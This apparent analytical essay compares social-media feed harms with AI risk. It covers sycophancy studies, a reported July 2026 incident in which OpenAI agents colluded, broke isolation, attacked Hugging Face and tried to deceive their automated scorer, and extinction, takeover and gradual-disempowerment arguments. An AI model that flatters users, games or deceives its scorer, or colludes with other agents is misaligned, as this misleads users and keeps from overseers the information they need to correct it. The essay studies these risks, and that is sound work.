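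Standard tests would probably have missed this. With 2 percent of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, where they made up three-quarters of the total in some runs, did little to prevent the harm but improved the test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

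The study was entirely simulated, and the researchers decided what the users would reward. They concede that one setting is unrealistic. In it, users were considering something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. This is close to Russell's mechanism, in which software changes people to score better later. But the conversations lasted only two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

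GPT-4o makes the first part of the result more credible, since OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval and got a more sycophantic model. But OpenAI's account describes a general change in tone, and the targeting of vulnerable people remains a finding about simulated users.

### What sycophancy does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common sycophancy was in 11 language models and tested its effects on people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every story, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them on average. Reddit readers' moral judgments aren't definitive,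 but that is a lot of disagreement in the writers' favor.

In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the other version, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When another 804 people read about invented quarrels and a single reply, the effects were two to three times as large.

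People nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 percent higher in both experiments, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training on approval goes wrong when people prefer sycophantic answers, and Cheng and colleagues found that preference in real people rather than simulated ones.

The study measured intentions right after the conversation, not whether anyone apologised. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been correct to feel more in the right. The quarrels were also deliberately minor.

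The evidence on serious harm is weaker. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show that the chatbot sometimes responded terribly to people in danger, but not how many of them would have been well without it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Any product that popular will have some users with these conditions, so the figure is better evidence of how many vulnerable people ChatGPT reaches than of how many it has made ill.

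OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As with teenagers and social media, the reason may be that unhappy people spend more time on it.

### Return visits and advertising

OpenAI denies that it builds ChatGPT to hold people's attention. According to *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether users got what they came for, and it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

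Return visits are a better measure than session length. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return is some evidence that the last visit was worthwhile. But HH also did well on return visits, and Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to go back to the chatbot that had just made them less willing to apologise. A return is weaker evidence when people misjudge what the conversation did for them.

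Competition also makes the measure hard to ignore. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Such a target may affect which of several versions employees decide to release, though it is not a reward signal for a model.

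Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to care how much people use ChatGPT. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that advertisements would come to the free version and the cheapest subscription. The company promised that advertisements would not influence answers and said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Fidji Simo, who signed the announcement, had earlier led the launch of advertising in Facebook's News Feed.

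OpenAI's advertising revenue has grown fast. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the annual rate at $1 billion by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief put it at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. The $3 billion figure is extrapolated from a shopping peak, so $2 billion is a better guide.

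Digiday's *In graphic detail* (2026) reports that most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or on outcomes such as sales. When a subscriber who pays a flat fee asks fewer questions, OpenAI spends less on computing. With advertising, OpenAI can earn money from each extra conversation about something to buy. That brings its incentives closer to Facebook's, though it does not show that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to prolong conversations or steer them towards shopping. In March the company said advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but outsiders would need to see its training rewards and A/B test results to judge whether it is keeping its promise.

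### Agents that worked on their own score

Developers can train and test agents on tasks that a program marks, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Flattery cannot raise the mark, but the mark is still a proxy for doing the intended task. An agent is reward hacking when it scores well without doing that task. For example, it might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

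The largest known example began with a test of cybersecurity skills that OpenAI ran in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The three investigators, whom OpenAI invited, were two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

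OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. They could pass only by deceiving the automated scorer, and they worked together on ways to do so. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and less an attempt to steal the answers. The agents also expected the scorer to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, so they spent much of their effort trying to evade a check that it never made.

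The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might help the other agents. The usual account of reward hacking, in which a system does whatever raises its own score, does not explain this behaviour. The investigators attribute it partly to a general inclination to help fellow agents.

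These conclusions about motives are tentative. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from what drives its behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the trained models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

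The investigation also does not establish that training on scores caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants inquiries into such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. Whatever the role of training, the circumstances partly explain the behaviour. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, given many of them no honest way to succeed, and failed to keep them apart, so later agents found hundreds of others already cheating.

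Cotra wrote afterwards that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though nobody has a way to measure that distance. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to get a passing score. The attack subsided once many of their runs had ended and they had found little that helped them fool the scorer.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

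The closest match is between GPT-4o and Facebook's 2018 formula. Both companies trained or tuned a product on users' reactions, saw good numbers, and overrode employees who thought something was wrong. GPT-4o arguably illustrates the technical lesson better, because OpenAI trained a sycophantic model after writing down that it did not want one, whereas a feed that keeps people scrolling does what its owner wants.

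The claim that nobody corrects such faults in time applies less well to newer AI. OpenAI withdrew the worst version within days and later said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But absurd praise is easy for users to notice. If a model misled only the most trusting 2 percent of its users, few of them would complain.

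Newer systems also have protections that feeds lacked. Developers can tell a model in ordinary words what they want, test it on questions about suicide or weapons before anyone uses it, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. A ranking formula can represent an instruction such as "do not exploit lonely people" only as another number. These advantages make some of the cruder mistakes of feeds less likely.

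Each protection has nevertheless failed in at least one of these cases. GPT-4o broke a written rule, passed its tests and reached hundreds of millions of people. In the study by Williams and colleagues, later training that rewarded the opposite behaviour overrode the model's safety training. The agents in July could state what was wrong with the attack but joined it anyway, so a system that understands an instruction may not follow it.

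An agent's mistakes can also lead to more than a feed's. A feed that makes a mistake puts existing posts in a bad order, and the software starts again the next time the user opens it. An agent acts on the results of its previous step, so a mistake can carry into later steps, and it can work in many domains. Testers can check thousands of single answers, but they cannot try every sequence of actions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes a machine that pushes its score as far as its constraints allow, so it fits this kind of agent better than a feed.

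Their result about safe correction, however, requires that the machine not obstruct attempts to change its goal. Like Facebook's ranking software, the agents in July were not resisting their developers, and in the cases the investigators examined, when the agents reasoned about falsifying records, their target was the automated scorer, never people. But developers rely on such scorers to learn how their systems behave. An agent that deceives the scorer withholds information developers need to correct it, even if it isn't trying to escape correction.

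The record of social media is little help in predicting this problem. No feed ever searched for ways to game the metric used to evaluate it, and the agents had no audience to please or keep. Feeds and agents are both evaluated by a measure that stands in for the real goal, but the evidence that agents will exploit this weakness comes from observing their behavior, not from feeds.

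## The steps from a badly chosen goal to extinction

Social-media feeds never came close to causing human extinction, and feeds ten times as addictive would not have done so either. The argument that AI could cause extinction requires a system that can override people, has a reason to do so, and can reach even the most remote communities. People who think this could happen describe a fast route, in which a superintelligence takes control and humanity dies soon afterwards, and a slow one, in which companies and governments hand so many tasks to AI that people lose the power to protect themselves.

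### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the claim in its title about any superintelligence built with methods like today's. The argument has five steps:

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals are not the ones its makers intended.
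3. It gains the means to override people.
4. It has reason to use them.
5. No one stops it in time.

Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, but nobody writes goals into those numbers or can reliably read them off afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. People came to enjoy sweet food and sex, and now buy artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. By the same reasoning, a system trained to please users might come to want something that only accompanied pleasing them during training. If it became powerful enough, it could pursue that thing without the users.

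Facebook's software raised the number that Facebook had chosen, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue a goal that nobody chose, even if its makers had picked a perfect measure. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face comes closer to what they describe, since some of OpenAI's agents helped others even though this probably lowered their own scores. But the analogy between AI training and evolution is loose, because developers can test a system before they release it, look for faults and train it again, and evolution could do none of that deliberately.

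Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two older ideas that link strange goals to danger. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system with any level of intelligence could have any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Such a disaster requires a system that has a hard goal, pursues it without limit, and is able to take the resources it needs.

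Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence that didn't hate people might still want the land, energy and matter they depend on, or might remove them because they could build a rival. It might also run so much industry that the waste heat made the planet uninhabitable.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has debated the point with Soares, objects that a system that cared about people even slightly could spare them with little sacrifice. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could expand into space would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. Yudkowsky replies that a system that does not care about people at all would have no reason to make even a small sacrifice for them. They disagree about whether training on human writing and approval would instill any such care, and nobody can yet check.

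The last step depends on how many chances people get to learn from their mistakes. Engineers have those chances while a system is too weak to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods that control a weak system may fail on one strong enough to escape, and that nobody can safely test the methods on such a system.

The history of feeds is relevant to some of these steps and not to others.

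| Step | What the history of feeds contributes |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence | Very little, except that companies press on when competition is strong |
| Its goals are not the intended ones | Some support, because companies chose poor measures and the software pursued them |
| It gains the means to override people | Nothing |
| It has reason to use them | Nothing, because no feed sought resources or protected itself |
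| No one stops it in time | The most support, because correction took years although the software did not resist |

Even for the last step, the comparison gives reasons for both more and less concern about AI. A system that hid its intentions or copied itself to other computers would be harder to correct than a ranking formula that any authorised engineer could edit. But Facebook's managers were weighing harm to other people against their own profits, and would have had more reason to act quickly if their own lives had been at stake.

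### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to describe one. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction if it left people able to restore the species.

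The RAND report covers nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls this a war game, but the conclusions rest on physical limits and the steps each attack would require, not on how anyone played a role in an exercise.

An AI might start a nuclear war if a government gave it a role in launch decisions, if it deceived leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or if it broke into the weapons' control systems. But the nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit the world's scattered population directly or irradiate all its farmland. Even if the AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction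 by this route.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, an epidemic would have to spare fewer than about one person in two million. These figures somewhat understate the danger, because one survivor in 10,000 means five people in a town of 50,000, and they might never find anyone else.

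The RAND team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected. The AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. It would need robots or human helpers to make and spread the pathogens, and it would have to keep running after the people who maintained its power supply had died. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but did not rule it out.

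Factories can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. Speeding up ordinary climate change would not be enough to cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. RAND called the more potent gases a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, but found it unclear what part AI would play.

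According to Vermeer's article in Scientific American, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it

An attacker could also combine methods. According to the report, as quoted by The Sociable, a pathogen might not have to be more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving population centres. Survivors of a partial disaster would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. RAND nevertheless concluded that extinction was not plausible unless someone or something deliberately sought it, and that even then the obstacles would be great.

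This answers Yudkowsky and Soares less directly than it seems to. In their argument, people may die because a system pursues resources, and RAND did not study a system that heats the planet as a by-product of its own industry. RAND argues that heating on the necessary scale could not be unintentional because whoever caused it would have to hide it from human observers, but hiding it would matter only while those observers could still stop it.

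### Whether AI could do without people

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues also make the need for human maintainers central to their objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* soon after the extinction statement of May 2023. Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google, and the other three work at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. All four accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible.

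Some sceptics argue that AI acting alone cannot wipe out humanity in any of the ways one species wipes out another, which are competing for resources, hunting or over-consumption, and changing the environment. People supply AI's energy, raw materials and chips. Before AI could manage without them, machines would have to run the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and robotics is developing much more slowly than software. A superintelligence would presumably understand that it depended on people and try to preserve humanity. People could also intervene at each major step towards full automation, and when deciding whether to give AI control over weapons of mass destruction.

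Anything like present AI systems would depend on people to keep running, so killing everyone suddenly would be self-defeating. But that dependence protects only the people the machines need, and only until their work is fully automated. A chip factory's skilled staff and suppliers are a small fraction of the world's eight billion people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a patient system to rely on people it hires or deceives until robots can replace them.

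Richards and colleagues cite the Late Devonian to show that intelligence does not decide which species survive. During that period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species disappeared. But this example counts against them, because if plants could do that without intelligence, an automated industry that changed the air or the climate could kill people unintentionally.

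Checkpoints help only if people act on them. Facebook's managers had several opportunities to change the 2018 ranking formula but kept most of it. An undergraduate at Dartmouth College argues in *A response to the Richards et al.'s “The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk”* that governments also have an incentive to give AI authority over infrastructure, because it could bring them economic and military advantages over other countries.

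The student also argues that an AI's plan could be possible even if people cannot foresee it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, makes the same point against RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It sees no reason why an AI much more capable than RAND's analysts would limit itself to the three methods they considered. People who argue this way often use the example of chess, where a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

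The point is valid, since a list of known methods can never prove that people are safe, but it gives no evidence that another method exists. However intelligent an AI was, it would need energy, equipment and time to act in the physical world, just as a grandmaster cannot win with only a king. Commenters on the Observatory's article asked for a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed. Someone replied, without naming a new weapon, that an AI in control of a population could make some people kill the others.

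That argument is better because it puts the takeover before the extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam had killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that had taken power by a similar show of strength could kill remote communities over decades, by any method, without needing to hide what it was doing.

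The example leaves out the German army, which was made up of people and was already in the country. An AI would need soldiers, robots or collaborators of its own. Still, RAND's estimates concern killing everyone before anyone can react, and taking control is easier than that.

### The slower route

Accounts of gradual loss of control have more in common with social-media feeds, because they start from ordinary commercial decisions. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that machine learning would make society much better at getting what it can measure, while progress on its other aims lagged. Police might reduce reported crimes without preventing crime, and advisers might raise their clients' reported satisfaction without improving their lives. At first people would notice these failures and correct the measures. As the systems improved, they would find ways to satisfy the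 new measures too, and people would gradually lose the ability to tell whether things were going well.

Facebook's 2018 formula, and Zuckerberg's reluctance to change it, closely fit the beginning of Christiano's story. But outsiders could still see what was wrong with the feed, and some of Facebook's staff told them. Christiano's catastrophe can happen only if people lose the ability to see such problems. The second half of his essay also describes sudden breakdowns caused by systems that have learned to expand their own influence.

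In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classified large-scale dangers by who would be accountable for them. Criminals or states might use AI as a weapon, a product might have a bigger or worse effect than its makers expected, or a company might knowingly tolerate harmful side effects. The evidence about Meta's managers belongs mostly in that last group. In the remaining category, many actors together cause the harm and nobody is clearly responsible.

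One scenario is a "production web" of automated companies. Each company automates because that makes it faster, and each prefers to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually the companies trade only with one another. They no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people, and their activities become harmful.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued more modestly that AI can make a catastrophe more likely without causing it, and that existing systems can already do so by shifting power and corrupting information. If feeds made people distrust health advice, for instance, an epidemic might kill more of them. Of all these accounts, theirs relies on the fewest assumptions beyond the existing evidence on feeds. But the field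 experiments found small effects on opinion and hostility, so the added danger may be small too, and something else would still have to cause the catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh combines many such effects in what she calls the accumulative hypothesis. Separate disruptions weaken the economy, politics and the military, and each makes the others worse. For example, a government that increases surveillance provokes resistance, and responds with more surveillance. Once these systems are fragile enough, a moderate shock causes an irreversible collapse. She imagines a 2040 in which deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Her scenario shows how the dangers might connect, but it does not show that they would do damage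 faster than people could repair it, as any forecast of collapse would need to.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain why people might lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. Payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of the American economy for more than a century. A state that depends on taxing its workers has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It can listen to its citizens less if it gets its revenue from oil instead.

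If AI did most of the work, governments could live on taxes from AI companies, and automated police could replace officers who might refuse an order. People would still vote, but they would have much less power to make a government respect the result. Attempts to repair one institution could also weaken another. For example, a government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government far more than it depended on them.

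Kulveit and colleagues treat recommendation algorithms as an early example of software shaping culture. These algorithms and A/B tests have made content more addictive, and many creators now adapt their work to suit the algorithms. Societies slowly learned to recognise such dangers, but AI might create new ones faster than people could learn. Harmful ideologies have also been limited because a movement that destroys its followers eventually has nobody left to spread its ideas. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human followers.

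Feeds resemble this process in that no one planned the harm and each step was profitable. But platforms have always needed people, because a feed with no users earns nothing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users quit once visiting makes them worse off. This dependence limited the harm but did not prevent it. The slow route becomes dangerous only when AI removes the dependence, which has not happened in the history of feeds.

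### Extinction or only disempowerment

Writers on this subject often use "existential" for both extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh, for example, counts such a decline as an existential catastrophe even if people survive it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. As an invented example, if total output grew twentyfold while people's share of it fell from 100 percent to 10 percent, their income would double, although they would direct little of the economy. If AI companies also bid for land and energy until food cost five times as much relative to everything else, people's whole income would buy only 40 percent as much food as it did before. People could therefore go hungry while the economy grew quickly.

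*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and people then cannot afford what they need to survive. Its proposed safeguards include meeting people's economic needs. A government still able and willing to do that would break the sequence, at least for a time.

Even mass hunger falls short of extinction. A family that grows its own food does not starve when the market price rises. To kill everyone, somebody or something must take the land from the people who live on it, or make the land unable to support them. Critch described such an outcome in 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, and put its probability at about 50 percent. In his scenario, automated industries become able to sustain one another without people, and humanity dies through pollution, exhausted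 resources, armed conflict or some combination of these.

RAND's finding about greenhouse gases makes this ending more credible, because it shows that industry could physically make the planet uninhabitable. RAND assumed that people would stop the production if they found out about it, but on Critch's route they would know and be unable to stop it. The account still needs industries that produce such gases in huge amounts, or do something equally destructive, and people's loss of political influence doesn't make such industries inevitable. People might instead survive for a very long time, in poverty or in comfort without power, so the slow accounts best support a prediction of permanent disempowerment.

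Anyone proposing these scenarios also has to explain why people would put up with the slide towards disaster. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh describe it happening without meaningful opposition. He argues that every feedback in their scenarios makes matters worse, although people have often organised against technologies and changed their course. This is somewhat unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit's group explain why attempts to resist might fail. But neither gives organised resistance as much weight as its historical record warrants. Even Meta, after years of delay, faced juries and agreed to pay the states billions of dollars.

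Resistance might not make the outcome safer. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. That conflict might stop the handover of power or turn into a war that kills enormous numbers of people. If RAND is right about nuclear weapons, some people would probably survive even that war.

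## Whether the warnings overestimate machine intelligence

To cause extinction by overpowering people, an AI would have to be far more capable than a ranking algorithm. Critics who say the warnings overestimate machine intelligence may mean that present systems are not intelligent, that superintelligence is a long way off, or that even a superintelligence would lack the power to defeat humanity. A person can hold any of these views without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

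### Intelligence as a misleading metaphor

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the words people use for AI lead them to expect too much of it. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she criticised "wishful mnemonics", names for programs and tests that are borrowed from human abilities. If researchers call a test "reading comprehension", a high score sounds like proof that the machine understands what it reads, even if it found the answers by exploiting patterns in the wording. She also rejected the assumption that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.

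Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, takes a similar view in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026). He considers intelligence a subjective judgement, more like beauty than height, so he sees no sense in asking when machines will have more of it than people. Passing the bar exam does not make a program a competent lawyer, because a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions.

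Metaphors can also shift blame. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* ("Opinion: Is 'superintelligence' approaching? Don't be fooled by AI companies' hype"), an essay in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, Gebru and Bender object to talk of "runaway" models. They say the hacking incidents of summer 2026 showed poor security, and that such language blames a product for its maker's failures. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complains that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate, and that journalists assume the people who build the technology know best.

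These are good reasons to distrust the word "intelligent", but the argument about extinction does not depend on it. To overpower people, an AI would need particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software, planning and persuading people, and researchers can test each of those separately. When a reader of Kaplan's essay asked whether he denied that AI was getting better at programming, writing and mathematics, he said he did not, and reported that colleagues across Stanford say it is transforming their fields.

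Kaplan's more important claim is that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. His example was the attack on Hugging Face, which had been in the news for a day. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the software to pursue advanced exploits, and on his account it finished its task and "dutifully reported its results". But the investigation published in August found that some agents had apparently put helping others ahead of their own tasks. Kaplan may be right that the agents did not want anything in the way a person does, but this made little difference to the company they broke into.

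### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects machines to match people eventually but doubts that language models will do it. Part of his reasoning is that text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world by watching and touching it. He has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long pieces of work. A model writes its answer one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that all *n* tokens stay on course is

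(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right, and an answer of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1 percent chance.

The formula holds only if mistakes can't be undone. An agent that runs its own code can read the error message and try again, so how fast success falls with task length has to be measured in practice. METR does this by giving AI systems software tasks and estimating how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

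Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May 2026, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Such work takes far more than a few thousand tokens, so the strong version of LeCun's argument has failed. His broader doubt may still hold. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suggests that much of the recent gain came from attaching tools such as code interpreters and checking programs to the language model, not from making the model larger.

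### What a 50 percent success rate leaves out

Marcus's main complaint is that half is a low bar. METR fits a curve of this form to its results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *T* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon as 4 hours. With a *T* of 16 hours, that makes *k* equal to 1. The table extends the curve to higher required success rates and compares it with LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant risk of fatal error.

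| Required success rate | Longest task on the fitted curve | Longest task with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and Marcus points out that nobody has published measurements at those levels. If they are roughly right, a system that succeeds at two-day jobs half the time is dependable only for jobs of a few minutes. The two columns are also fairly close, which suggests that LeCun was partly right about how errors build up but far too pessimistic about how often they occur.

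Low reliability is less reassuring when an AI can keep trying. If an attack on a computer network works half the time, ten independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. Retrying is less useful in a secret attempt to seize power, because the first failure might expose the AI.

The horizon estimates are also uncertain. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the times for the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the human testers were a small and biased sample, and that the tasks are unlike most jobs because a program can score all of them, none involves working with or against other people, and few carry a severe penalty for a single mistake.

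The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, a possible bias that remains untested.

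Fithian (2026) raises a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive and the more recent progress look more impressive.

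### Results from real research work

Better evidence about how AI performs on real work, rather than on tests, has been available since September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November, reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

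That is fast improvement, but from a much lower level than METR's horizons would suggest. Results also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the software that runs finished models. These are the company's own estimates, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can need substantial correction.

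Using company data on real tasks, Naam calculated 80 percent horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap may arise because METR's estimates assume a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts predicted.

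METR has responded to such criticism by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, announced the change on 20 November and warned that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. In one new task, AI systems designed tests of AI for METR's staff to score. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the essay "AI as Normal Technology", said this did not surprise him.

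The likely reason is that developers can train a system by trial and error only if they can tell whether it succeeded. A program can check code and mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was good.

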